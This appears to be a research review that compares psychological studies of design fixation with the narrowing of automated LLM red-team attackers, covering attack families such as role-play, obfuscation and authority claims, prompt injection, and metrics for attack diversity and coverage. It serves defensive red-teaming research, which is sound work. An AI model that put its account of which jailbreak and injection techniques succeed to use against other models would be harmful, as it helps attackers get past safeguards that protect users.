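# Design fixation and the narrowing of automated red-team attacks: does clearing the context restore coverage?

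## What is being compared, and why does coverage matter?

Design fixation is the tendency of people to carry features of an early example or idea into their later ideas, even when those features are unhelpful. Psychologists look for it by showing some participants a sample solution to a problem and checking how much of it reappears in their own solutions. People who test AI systems have seen a similar pattern when they have one language model write attacks on another, often with its earlier attacks in view. The attacks can cluster into a few kinds and miss others. If the cause is the same, a simple remedy to try is deleting the earlier attacks so that the model starts afresh.

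### The red-teaming loop

Automated red-teaming uses a model to write inputs that test whether another model will fail. The model that writes the attacks is the attacker, and the model under test is the target. A judge, which may be a third model or an ordinary program, reads the target's response and decides whether the attack worked. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) frames the problem this way. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores each verdict as 1 or 0 and averages the scores over all test cases to get the attack success rate. Some researchers instead count a test case as a success if any of several attacks on it worked, which gives the same attacker a higher rate.

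Automated red-teaming becomes a loop when the result of an attack goes back to the attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a large current example from OpenAI. The attacker saves a draft attack to a file, submits it to the target, receives a record of what the target did and feedback from judge models, then edits the draft and submits it again. OpenAI used attacks from this system to train GPT-5.6. Most attacks in this literature are either jailbreaks, which try to get a model to produce material it should refuse, or prompt injections, which plant instructions in a web page, email or other document that the model reads while working for its user. The purpose is to find and patch weaknesses before real attackers exploit them, as OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains for the company's browser agent.

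An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same basic technique, whatever their wording. Role-play is one family, and obfuscation of the request is another. An attack's family is separate from its goal. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes using one model to brainstorm things the target should refuse, and a second model, trained to attack, to try each one on the target. This varies the goals but does not by itself vary the techniques. Beutel and colleagues still found attacks with quite different goals that followed a single stylistic pattern.

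### What a context reset deletes

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampling rule draws one, and that token joins the text used to compute the next probabilities. The context and the weights determine these probabilities. The context is all the text the model takes as input while it writes, including its instructions, any earlier attacks placed there, and the part of the new attack it has already written. The weights are numbers that training has set and that stay the same while the model writes. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) writes the probability of the next token as π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), where x is the prompt, y_<t is the attack so far, and θ stands for the weights.

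A session is one run of generation in which the context accumulates. A context reset deletes the accumulated text, so that the next attack starts from the original instructions alone. In Tava's notation, the reset shortens x and leaves θ unchanged. The next attack is then a new sample from the distribution that the instructions and the weights produce together, and how much it differs from the old ones depends on how wide that distribution is. It also depends on the sampling rule. Beutel and colleagues evaluated their attackers at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. An attacker that is reset at that setting and given the same instructions should write the same attack again.

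Earlier attacks can influence later ones by three routes, and a reset closes only one of them.

The most obvious way for earlier attacks to narrow later ones is through the attacker's context. Beutel and colleagues had their attacker write a sequence of attacks on one goal, with the earlier attacks and their results still in view. GPT-Red also works in sequence, and Wallace and colleagues found that a model that could see its previous attempts succeeded more often than the same model making independent attempts with the same number of queries to the target. They didn't measure the range of techniques in that comparison, so the extra successes could have come from one family or many. Resetting the context prevents earlier attacks from influencing later ones this way, but it also removes anything the attacker learned about the target during the session. Keeping earlier attacks in view doesn't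 necessarily narrow later ones, and Beutel and colleagues did so to increase variety, rewarding the attacker for differing from what it had already tried.

Earlier attacks can also influence later ones when developers use them to train the attacker. That influence is stored in the weights, so deleting text from the context can't remove it. Tava's experiment isolates this effect fairly well. A 14-billion-parameter attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 test behaviors per training job, a judge marked the successes, and training made successful attacks more probable. The attacker's prompt contained the behavior to test and the setting of an authorized safety evaluation, but no descriptions or examples of strategies. After 24 training updates, attack diversity retention (ADR) was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs. ADR is the average distance between the trained attacker's attacks on the same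 behavior, divided by the same average before training, so the attacks had lost more than a third of their original spread. Every attack already began from a clean context, so a reset would have had nothing to delete.

The remaining route is an archive outside the model that feeds examples back in. AutoRedTeamer keeps a long-term record of test cases and the attacks chosen for them. For each new case, it looks up similar old cases and the attack strategies that succeeded on them. Its operators can also load the record from earlier red-teaming sessions. Clearing the context leaves the archive intact, so the next lookup can bring back the same few strategies. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) report in *AutoPI* that two of the seven strategies in a system named PIMiner supply about 80% of the examples that go into its attacker's context. To give a system like this a clean start, a developer has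 to clear the context and also either empty the archive or switch off retrieval.

Real systems mix these routes. Beutel and colleagues' attacker had been trained and could also see its own past attacks, so if its attacks cluster, the clustering alone does not show which route caused it.

### Why a high success rate is not enough

Suppose a developer keeps a list of 20 attack families and gives two attackers 2,000 attempts each. Attacker A produces 1,000 successful attacks, all from one family. Attacker B produces 50, spread over ten families. A's success rate is 50%, compared with 2.5% for B. Coverage is the share of families on the list with at least one successful attack, which is 5% for A and 50% for B. A developer who saw only A's results might fix one weakness, watch A's success rate fall towards zero, and release a model with at least nine other weaknesses. B's results would show the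 developer ten weaknesses, with about five examples of each.

Five examples are few to train on, and A's thousand would be far better for checking that a fix still works when the attack is reworded. Coverage is also flawed because it counts one lucky success as much as a thousand, so the developer wants both numbers. *SoK* (2026), the taxonomy paper from which Damianakis and Psounis take their list of families, treats coverage as a question of which classes of attack a test exercises, not how many prompts it uses.

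Coverage matters because robustness depends on the worst case, and an outsider needs only one technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis express this as an inequality. For each family, they take the share of scenarios the target withstands when the attacker does its best within that family. The target is only as robust as the lowest of those shares. A test that tries only some families reports the lowest share among them, which can never be below the lowest share overall. The test therefore overstates the target's robustness unless it includes the weakest family.

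Damianakis and Psounis cite a case from Google DeepMind's own testing. An adaptive attacker with 150 attempts and a free choice of technique failed against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 60% of scenarios, but it failed in only 36% when restricted to a single family, a form of structural spoofing. A general search can therefore leave much of one family unexplored. The two also report results from another red-teaming system, ASPIRE. A search that only exploited what already worked had a higher success rate than one that only explored (45.5% to 40.0%), but it found 24 distinct vulnerabilities while the exploring search found 81. ASPIRE's unit is a combination of consequence, method and environment, which is finer than a family, but success rate and vulnerability count still rank the searches in opposite orders.

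Gaps in coverage can also pass into the next model, because developers train on the attacks they find. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, added machine-generated attacks to the training set of a small target model. The generated attacks clustered on two templates. After training, the success rate of one attack family left out of the training set rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The average success rate across all the fixed attacks left out of training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the narrow training set helped overall, but unevenly. A five-point rise on one small model is weak evidence on its own. Damianakis and Psounis report a similar effect at a much larger scale from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In their account, training to recognize injections in the results of software tools made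 early versions of a model more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes in.

Wallace and colleagues therefore list variety among the goals for their attacker, which "should not collapse to a single style of attack". They want a developer to be able to spend a great deal of computing power training against one varied attacker, rather than needing many specialized ones.

### Two questions and the rival explanations

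Collapse means that generated attacks are concentrated in a few families. The two questions are whether fixation explains collapse and whether clearing the context corrects it. Fixation in a model would mean that an attack already in the context makes another attack from the same family more likely.

Whether fixation narrows the attacks and whether clearing the context restores coverage are separate questions. Fixation could be real and a reset could still fail, because something else keeps the attacks similar once the earlier ones are gone. A reset could also help for reasons unrelated to fixation. For instance, it removes the judge's feedback along with the earlier attacks, and misleading feedback might have caused the narrowing. No published study seems to have tested these two questions directly on red-team attacks, so part of the evidence has to come from other tasks and may not apply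 here.

Three explanations other than fixation could account for the narrowing. The first is that the attacker may have a narrow starting distribution, so it favors a few families from its very first attack, with no earlier attacks in its context. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites earlier research, outside red-teaming, in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training step that uses human preferences to shape a model's answers, reduced the diversity of a model's output. If this is the cause, a reset returns the attacker to the same narrow distribution.

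Reward for success is another possible cause of narrowing. According to He and colleagues, once one formulation works reliably, training raises the probability of nearby formulations and suppresses alternatives that earn less reward in the short run. In the jailbreak experiments of Beutel and colleagues, an attacker trained with no reward for variety succeeded 96% of the time, with an average distance of 0.02 between its attacks. The untrained attacker's attacks were more varied, with an average distance of 0.24, but they succeeded only 1% of the time, so variety alone does not make an attacker effective. An archive that returns only successful attacks puts the same pressure on a model without changing its weights.

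Faulty measurement can also overstate or understate variety. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers can satisfy a reward for diversity by varying the wording around a few strategies. *CoFiBreak* (2026) finds a related fault in embedding distance, a common measure that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The distance depends partly on what an attack asks for, so two attacks that use the same technique can look far apart if their goals differ.

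The opposite mistake is to see collapse where there is none. Coverage counts only families with at least one success, so a family can be missing because the target resisted it or because the attempts ran out. Damianakis and Psounis built their attacker to sweep through all 132 entries at the finest level of their list. Against one target, 54 of them never appeared in a successful attack. The sweep stopped at the first success in each scenario, so some of the 54 may be missing only because they came late in the order.

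## What did experiments on people find?

In Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments of 1942, participants solved a series of puzzles about measuring out water, and the same method worked for every one. Luchins then gave them a puzzle that didn't suit the method, and they typically tried the method anyway. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. The concept of design fixation grew out of experiments like these, according to *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017), a report on a workshop of researchers in the field.

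Researchers have to infer fixation on a design problem from what people copy, because the problem has many acceptable answers. A person stuck on a water-jar puzzle is easy to spot because the puzzle has a right answer.

### Jansson and Smith's flawed examples

David Jansson and Steven Smith published the first experiments on design fixation in 1991. *Methodological diversity and theoretical integration* (Crilly, 2019) describes three studies with students and a fourth with professional designers. The students' problems included a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some participants received the written brief with a picture of an example solution, while the control group received only the brief.

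The groups were small. An anonymous outline of the paper, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), lists 31 mechanical engineering students in the measuring cup study, 15 without the example and 16 with it, and 13 professional engineers, all from one company in Texas, in the fourth study. Groups of that size can show that an effect exists, but they give only a rough estimate of its size.

To measure fixation, Jansson and Smith compared designs by people who had seen an example with designs by people who hadn't. For the bicycle rack, according to the outline, they counted how many designs each person produced and how many of those sat on top of the car, used suction cups or had railings for the tires. For the coffee cup, they counted designs that had straws, had mouthpieces or would leak. People who had seen the example repeated its key features more often, and the professionals showed the effect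 too.

The examples were deliberately flawed. The coffee-cup brief, as reproduced in cmudrc's *Ideation disposable spill proof coffee cup*, ruled out straws and mouthpieces, two of the features Jansson and Smith later counted. Copying a good feature may be efficient, since an engineer who sees a sound way to hold a bicycle has no reason to invent another. But efficiency can't explain why participants copied features the brief forbade, or why some continued to do so after Jansson and Smith had told them to avoid a particular feature. Crilly notes that researchers took this as a sign that the copying was unconscious.

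People also copied the example's omissions. The example measuring cup had no device to deal with overflow, and participants who saw it tended to leave one out of their own designs. But Jansson and Smith found no drop in the number of designs participants produced.

### Toys and creatures

These results had two other possible explanations. Each example solved its problem, though imperfectly, so participants who had seen it may have struggled to think of a second solution. They may also have assumed that the experimenters wanted something similar. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, tried to rule out both explanations. They asked psychology students to invent toys, and creatures for an imaginary planet, so there was no practical problem to solve. In their first experiment, 94 students were told to draw as many new and different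 designs as they could in 20 minutes for each task. About half of them first looked at three examples for 90 seconds, and the experimenters then took the examples away.

The three creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail. The three toys all used a ball and electronics and involved a lot of physical activity. For each participant, Smith and colleagues worked out the proportion of designs with each of the three features, then averaged the three proportions. The table gives the group averages from all three experiments.

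| Experiment and task | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: toys | 22% | 35% |
| 1: creatures | 11% | 24% |
| 2: toys, straight after the examples | 21% | 31% |
| 2: toys, 23 minutes after | 16% | 32% |
| 2: creatures, straight after the examples | 19% | 42% |
| 2: creatures, 23 minutes after | 10% | 26% |
| 3: creatures, no extra instruction | 16% | 25% |
| 3: creatures, with a request to be different | 16% | 33% |
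| 3: creatures, with a request to be similar | 16% | 44% |

The effect is reliable but moderate. In the first experiment, toys had an average of about one of the three features when their designers had seen the examples, and about two thirds of a feature when they had not. Antennae, which all three example creatures had, appeared on 17% of creatures in the examples group and 5% in the control group. Both groups produced about three designs per person. Even a strong fixation effect in this kind of experiment only makes the example features more common, and people still draw many designs without them.

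The third experiment tested whether participants copied the examples because they were trying to please the experimenters. It split 80 students into four equal groups. The average was 25% in the group that saw the examples without extra instruction and 44% in the group asked to imitate them, which suggests that the first group was not already trying to imitate. Another group was told that examples like these restrict people's creativity and that their ideas should be as different as possible. Their average was 33%, well above the control group's 16%. Smith and colleagues concluded that the copying was unintentional. With 20 people per group, the individual comparisons are shaky, and the difference between the control group and the group given examples without extra instruction was only marginally significant here. But there was no sign that asking for different ideas reduced copying.

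Counting copied features can also miss some of an example's influence. In *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task*, Marsh, Bink and Hicks (1999) showed people example creatures whose shared features all related to hostility. Participants then drew hostile features that none of the examples contained, which a count of copied features would have treated as original.

### Where the effect weakens or disappears

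Later researchers have found fixation many times. *Using fMRI to deepen our understanding of design fixation*, a 2022 brain-imaging study of engineering designers, detected a statistically significant effect in their designs. But the effect depends a good deal on who the participants are and what they see.

Purcell, Williams and Gero (1993), in *Fixation Effects*, repeated the original procedure with designers from several disciplines and added a second example picture. They found clear fixation when both the discipline and the picture matched the original experiment, and none otherwise. They considered whether fixation depends on a match between the principles in the example and the designer's training. On that explanation, a mechanical engineer who recognizes a mechanism in a drawing may reuse it, while an industrial designer would find less in the same drawing to reuse. In *Design and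 other types of fixation* (1996), Purcell and Gero wrote that there had been little systematic evidence on when design fixation occurs.

Training can't fully explain fixation. In 2005, Chrysikou and Weisberg found it among psychology undergraduates with no background in design, who copied the physical details of the pictures. Purcell's designers had mostly adopted more abstract principles. Perttula and Liikkanen suggest in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (2006) that inexperience explains the difference. They also cite an earlier study in which people reproduced examples most when these contained statistically common ideas.

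Examples can help as well as hinder. Perttula and Liikkanen gave eight engineering students four example designs for a device that waters house plants, and recorded them thinking aloud. The students produced 47 partial solutions that were not in the examples. For 13 of these, the student referred to an example just before producing the solution. Vasconcelos and others reported in the *Journal of Mechanical Design* that one type of example encouraged similar ideas while another type discouraged them.

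Copying is also not the same as a loss of creativity. Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1996), in *How examples may (and may not) constrain creativity*, reproduced the copying effect in three experiments but qualified it after looking at other measures, including how much people produced. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, in *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, cite studies in which examples reduced the number of ideas, increased it or left it unchanged.

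Crilly complains that nearly all of this research uses students who work alone for an hour or less on an early-stage problem, and that researchers then score the sketches. The evidence from real projects is mostly anecdotal. *Creativity and fixation in the real world* (2019) retells one good example, from Kenneth Grange's work on a British high-speed train. The engineers had always built locomotives and carriages separately, and locomotives needed buffers for shunting. The new train didn't need them because it would stay permanently coupled, but nobody noticed until Grange, an industrial designer who wanted a cleaner shape, pressed the point. The engineers were following a decades-old precedent rather than an example an experimenter had shown them.

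### Would people have had those ideas anyway?

Perttula and Liikkanen raised the most awkward objection to the fixation literature. People asked for ideas tend to start with common ones, because those come to mind easily. An experimenter who wants a sensible example tends to choose a common idea too. So the example's features might have appeared in people's drawings even if nobody had seen the example.

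The second part of the objection is about how researchers count new ideas. Suppose a person has n ideas, and each independently falls into category i with probability p_i. The expected number of different categories is then the sum, over all categories, of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. If the researcher doesn't count categories that were already in the examples, their terms drop out of the sum. With ten ideas, a category with a probability of 0.3 would have contributed 0.97 to the total, and one with a probability of 0.02 only 0.18. An example from a common category can therefore lower its viewer's expected count by almost one, even if seeing it has no effect on the person's thinking. Perttula and Liikkanen call this the sampling probability effect.

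Their plant-watering experiment tested this. Eight students worked with the four examples and eight without, each for 20 minutes. The researchers divided every design into four functions (water source, regulation, water movement and power) and sorted the solutions to each function into categories. Students with examples averaged 9.4 ideas and covered 12.9 categories, while those without averaged 8.8 ideas and covered 13.0 categories. When the researchers excluded categories already used in the examples, the first group's category count fell to 6.0. The control group's stayed at 13.0 because its members had seen no examples to repeat.

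So the examples appeared to halve the number of new categories, but the range of the students' ideas hardly changed. The groups also used the examples' own categories at about the same rate. The researchers found no significant difference in any of the 14 they compared, as their account predicts but fixation does not.

With only eight people per group, a moderate amount of copying could easily go undetected. Perttula and Liikkanen list other reasons why their result might differ from earlier ones. They showed four varied examples instead of one, told participants not to replicate them, and used an easy problem with many solutions. Their participants also had about nine ideas each, compared with three or four in the earlier studies. Fixation may be strongest at the start of a session and then wear off.

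The objection doesn't invalidate the earlier experiments, because they had control groups. Antennae were rare among people who had seen no examples and more than three times as common among people who had. Sampling probability can't account for that difference, because under that explanation the example doesn't change a person's own tendencies. But the objection does show that repetition alone isn't enough to establish copying. Without a group that never saw the example, a researcher can't distinguish copying from a common idea occurring twice. The same problem arises with a language model that favors a few attack families from its first attempt.

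Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly asked first-year engineering students at Cambridge for ways to avoid buying a growing child ever-larger bicycles. Five groups saw a drawing of a modular bicycle with swappable parts, and a sixth, the control group, saw no drawing. Bicycles made up between 84% and 95% of the ideas in the groups that saw the drawing, and 60% in the control group. Without the control group, the results would have looked like severe fixation, but the drawing can account for at most the difference of 24 to 35 percentage points.

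The groups that saw the drawing produced slightly fewer bicycles per person than the group that didn't, but far fewer ideas of any other kind. The 28 students who saw no example had 27 ideas that weren't bicycles, while the 136 students in the five other groups had 23 in total. The modular principle hardly spread, appearing in 18% of ideas without the example and in 5% to 23% with it. A researcher who scored only modularity would have found no fixation, even though there was a lot in the type of object students chose.

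Even that loss of variety may be partly due to time spent drawing. Students who had seen a careful annotated sketch tended to produce careful annotated sketches, which take longer than the few words that students without the drawing often jotted down. In *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* (2018), Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments and found this pattern in two of them.

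### Why an example might stick

Smith and colleagues explain fixation through memory, comparing it with part-list cueing. When people memorize a list and are then given some of the items as hints, they recall fewer of the remaining items than people who get no hints. The usual explanation is that the items compete for recall, and the hinted ones are so easy to retrieve that they keep coming to mind in place of the others. An example might similarly keep coming to mind in place of ideas a person would otherwise have had.

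On this account, the example needn't come from an experimenter. Whatever people recall first from a list makes the rest harder to recall, and a person's own first idea could also block later ones. The evidence for this is weaker. In drawing experiments by Thomas Ward, people who said they had started from a particular animal on Earth drew less unusual creatures than people who hadn't. But Ward did not assign the starting points, and less inventive people may be more inclined to start from a familiar animal.

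Perttula and Liikkanen doubt that competition in memory is enough to explain fixation. They argue that experimenters choose their examples more or less arbitrarily, so there is no particular reason for an example to be more memorable than the solutions a person already knows. They think it more likely that an example changes how people see the problem, much as Luchins's run of puzzles did. Someone who has just looked at a modular bicycle may think the task is about bicycles. If that is right, two or more quite different examples should prevent fixation, because they suggest different views of the problem.

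Another explanation is unconscious borrowing, or cryptomnesia, in which a person remembers an idea but forgets where it came from and offers it as original. Chrysikou and Weisberg proposed this as one reason their participants copied faulty features, since few people would knowingly borrow a mistake. Perttula and Liikkanen point out that the supporting evidence comes mostly from tests in which people try to identify the source of an idea after the session, which is different from copying a picture they saw a minute ago. They also cite a 2002 study by Landau and colleagues, in which people copied less when the experimenters made them pay more attention to where ideas came from, for example by varying whether the examples were physically present. Keeping an example in view may therefore help people avoid copying it.

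Some copying is probably deliberate. A designer who has found a good way to regulate the flow of water may keep it and redesign the tank. In the plant-watering experiment, students said they were building on an earlier idea in 64% of cases when they had examples and 57% when they did not. This reuse would count as fixation in a tally of features, even though the designer is making progress.

### Breaks, warnings and teaching

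If an example blocks other ideas by being too easy to recall, time away from the problem should help. Smith and Steven Blankenship studied this with word puzzles in which participants look for one word that goes with three others. The answer for "apple", "house" and "family" is "tree". Participants who first studied misleading pairs, such as "apple" with "pie", solved fewer puzzles. Smith and Blankenship suggest that a break helps, an effect known as incubation, because the misleading words fade from memory and stop blocking the right one. A 2009 meta-analysis by Sio and Ormerod found that breaks help overall, though less when people fill them with demanding work.

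The evidence on copying from examples is less encouraging. In their second experiment, with 91 students, Smith and colleagues showed the examples for both tasks at the start, so 23 minutes passed before the second task began. For creatures, the average fell from 42% straight after the examples to 26% after the delay. But the control group's average also fell, from 19% to 10%, because the task came second. The gap between the groups shrank from 23 percentage points to 16, which wasn't a statistically significant change. For toys, the gap grew from 10 points to 16. Only 25 of the 91 students were in the control group, and participants spent the delay working on the other design task. A longer or less demanding break might work better.

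Warnings reduced copying in some experiments but not in others. Jansson and Smith's participants copied features they had been told to avoid, and asking students to be different did not reduce copying in Smith and colleagues' third experiment. But in 2010, Yilmaz and colleagues reported less copying after telling people not to reproduce the examples. Chrysikou and Weisberg found that pointing out an example's flaws did not stop people from repeating them, but telling people to avoid the flaws did.

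Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly varied the instructions above a drawing of a modular bicycle. One group read "make sure you do not use features from this example in your own work". A second read a milder version, a third read no instruction, and two more were told to copy features, one mildly and one strictly. The researchers counted how many of five structural features, such as bendable spokes and an hourglass-shaped frame, appeared in each idea. The average was 0.12 under the strict ban, 0.30 under the mild one and 0.15 with no instruction. None of these differed reliably from the average of 0.36 in a group that never saw the drawing. Mild encouragement to copy raised the average to 1.00, and a strict instruction to copy raised it to 1.43.

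Encouragement clearly works. The result is weak evidence that warnings fail, because people who saw the drawing without any instruction copied almost none of its structural features, so the prohibitions had little to prevent. It is more telling that even the strict ban didn't bring back the ideas that weren't bicycles. Students obeyed it by leaving out the spokes and the frame, but they still designed bicycles.

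Teaching people about fixation looks more promising. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Howard and colleagues (2013) had 12 teams of master's students work on three of Jansson and Smith's problems. Teams that had learned about fixation and its effects used fewer of the example's features than the control teams (p = 0.025). For the final problem, the researchers tried the "Bad Ideas" method, which is meant to free people's thinking by having them start from bad ideas and work towards better ones, but the share of copied features rose. The sample was small, and the method came last, on a different problem, so tiredness or the problem itself may have contributed to the rise.

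Practicing designers say something similar. Crilly interviewed designers at innovation consultancies about how they deal with fixation, and *Thinking inside the box*, from the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering, summarizes their answers. They used various formal methods to promote creative thinking, but they said the most effective protection was reflecting on earlier occasions when they had been stuck. These are the designers' own impressions and are not backed by a count of copied features.

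## Do automated attacks collapse onto a few families, and how can one tell?

Several teams that train attackers have seen them narrow. In preliminary experiments for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained together with a single target often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Narrowing was also more likely when they trained only the attacker and kept the target fixed. They published no diversity score, and judged variety by reading the attacks and by testing whether they transferred between models. For the transfer test, they took attacks that an early version had found against one of nine models and replayed them on the other eight. Some failed there, so the attacker had adapted to particular targets. The replays don't show how many techniques it used, because a small detail can stop an attack from working elsewhere.

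Reading the attacks is a reasonable way to notice a severe collapse, but it can't show whether an attacker has lost a tenth of its variety or half, or which of two attackers is more varied. Researchers use several metrics to measure variety, and these can rank the same attackers differently.

### Measures that compare texts

The simplest measures detect repeated wording. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes a common one called self-BLEU. A BLEU score reflects how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the attacker's own previous attacks as the references, so a high score means the attacker is reusing its phrases.

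Self-BLEU detects an attacker that keeps pasting the same sentences, but misses one that writes the same role-play attack ten times with different characters, because nearly every phrase is new. It can also make a role-play attack and an obfuscation attack look similar if both quote the same long request.

Embedding distance is less sensitive to wording, because an embedding model maps texts with similar meanings to similar vectors, or lists of numbers. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. To score a set of attacks, a researcher averages the distance over all pairs, so a set of eight attacks requires averaging 28 distances.

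Its weakness, as *CoFiBreak* found, is that it also reflects what the attacker is asking for. *SoK* tested how well embeddings capture technique by clustering attack templates and comparing the clusters with its own taxonomy. When the embedding model was instructed to represent how a prompt is constructed, the agreement was about halfway between chance and a perfect match. It was clearly lower without the instruction.

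Attack diversity retention (ADR) removes part of this problem by comparing attacks only with other attacks on the same test behavior, so that what they ask for stays the same. Tava calculates it in two steps. For each behavior b, d_b(u) is the average cosine distance between all pairs of valid attacks after u training updates. An attack is valid if it has a reasonable length and isn't itself a refusal. The ratio is then

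ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

where d_b(0) is the same average for the untrained attacker, and both sums cover the behaviors with at least two valid attacks at both points. In the second of Tava's three runs, the average distance fell from 0.228 before training to 0.137 at the end, which gives an ADR of 0.60. A value of 1 means that the attacker kept its original spread, and a value above 1 means that the spread grew.

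ADR also has limitations. It is relative, so an attacker that was narrow to begin with can score 1. It measures only variety within a behavior, so an attacker that used a different technique for each behavior, but always the same one for any given behavior, would have a low ADR despite its wide coverage. It counts failed attacks as much as successful ones. Longer attacks also tend to lie closer together, so an attacker that simply learns to write more will lose some ADR. Before any training, the shortest third of Tava's pairs had an average distance of 0.24 to 0.26, depending on the run, compared with about 0.20 for the longest third.

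### Measures that count families

The alternative is to sort the successful attacks into families and look at each family's share. Suppose a list has eight families and an attacker has 100 successes, with 70 in one family, 20 in another and 10 in a third. The successes fall in three of the eight families, so coverage is 3/8, or 0.375.

Entropy takes into account how uneven the split is. If p_i is the share of family i, the entropy is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, and here it comes to

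0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80.

The highest possible entropy with eight families is ln 8, or 2.08, which an attacker reaches by spreading its successes evenly among them. This attacker's entropy is 0.39 of that maximum. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of families, which is the number of equally common families that would have the same entropy. Because this attacker's successes are spread unevenly over three families, its effective number is only about 2.2.

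The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares. Here it is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. It equals the chance that two successes drawn at random with replacement belong to the same family. Squaring gives large families more weight, so the index depends mainly on the dominant family, and rare families barely affect it.

A more extreme split shows how these measures differ from coverage. If 98 of the successes were in one family and the other two families had one each, coverage would still be 0.375, but entropy would fall to 0.05 of its maximum, the Herfindahl index would rise to 0.96, and there would be about 1.1 effective families. However, entropy hardly changes when an attacker finds a single success in a new family, which may be the discovery a developer most wants.

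All of these figures depend on the list and on who applies the labels. They are also calculated as if each attack belonged to one family, but according to *SoK*, real attacks usually combine several techniques. With several labels per attack, the shares add up to more than 1, and the formulas for entropy and the Herfindahl index no longer work unchanged. Damianakis and Psounis instead use the Jaccard distance, which for two attacks is 1 minus the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average distance between successful attacks was 0.33 for one attacker and 0.60 for another, so the second attacker's successes had less in common. But attacks with fewer labels tend to overlap less, so the measure favors attackers that write short, simple attacks.

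### Coverage at equal numbers of successes

Damianakis and Psounis calculate coverage for one target across a whole benchmark, at each level of their taxonomy (six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques). They take the first success in each scenario, whichever attacker produced it, and have Claude Opus 5.5 label the text three times without telling it where the text came from. A technique counts if at least two of the three labelings include it.

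Coverage grows with the number of successes, through the same sampling effect that Perttula and Liikkanen pointed out in studies of people. To compare attackers fairly, one can draw the same number of successes, k, from each and count the families in the draw. If n_f of an attacker's N successes are in family f, the expected count is

Σ_f [1 − C(N − n_f, k) / C(N, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the example with 70, 20 and 10 successes, a random draw of ten includes the largest family almost every time, the middle one 90% of the time and the smallest 67% of the time. The expected number of families is 2.6 instead of 3.

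Damianakis and Psounis used this as a separate check on their coverage figures. They compared their system, AutoPI, with three other attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Climbing the Hill (CtH) trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, PIMiner draws on a library of strategies, and AutoDojo has a model revise attacks in a loop. AutoPI appears twice in the table because they ran it once through the whole taxonomy and once on variants of a single starting attack.

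| Attacker | Techniques, all successes (of 34) | Techniques, 98 successes | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, whole taxonomy | 31 | 22.9 | 0.47 |
| PIMiner | 22 | 20.4 | 0.45 |
| AutoDojo | 21 | 18.9 | 0.26 |
| CtH | 21 | 16.5 | 0.32 |
| AutoPI, one starting attack | 20 | 14.9 | 0.41 |

AutoPI has nine more techniques than PIMiner in the raw count, but only 2.5 more at equal numbers of successes. CtH and AutoDojo tie in the raw count, but CtH, which has a large number of successes, falls behind when the two are compared at equal numbers.

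The methods rank differently in the embedding column. AutoPI's run from one starting attack covers the fewest techniques, yet its texts are farther apart than those of CtH or AutoDojo. With a second embedding model, PIMiner overtakes AutoPI's full run, so the top method by embeddings alone depends on the model. The taxonomy isn't neutral either, since AutoPI generates its attacks from the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use to score them. AutoDojo also skips the largest and hardest group of tasks, so its attacks come from a different mix of scenarios.

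The three rival attackers show that an attacker can cover a decent range of techniques and still rely heavily on a few. CtH reached 21 of the 34 techniques, but more than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority and 95% argued that the model had some obligation to comply. PIMiner's three most common techniques appeared in 93%, 74% and 72% of its successes. Five techniques each appeared in at least 76% of AutoDojo's successes.

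Wang and colleagues define "coverage" differently, as the share of cells that contain an attack in a 154-cell grid of 14 kinds of harm and 11 attack styles. An attacker that used one style for all 14 harms would fill 9% of the grid, while one that used all 11 styles for a single harm would fill only 7%, although its techniques are far more varied. A cell counts as filled no matter how well its attack works, and they track effectiveness with a separate score.

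### Tava's three runs

Tava set out to reproduce an earlier result from Microsoft. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and targets against each other. Their best attackers succeeded on at least 90% of test goals against GPT-4.1, but training tended to push the attacks toward a few framings. The researchers tried two remedies that act on token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. One improved diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept token entropy stable but did not change the dominant strategy. Token entropy is a poor guide to the variety of techniques because a model can spread its probability over many next tokens and still write a fictional scenario every time.

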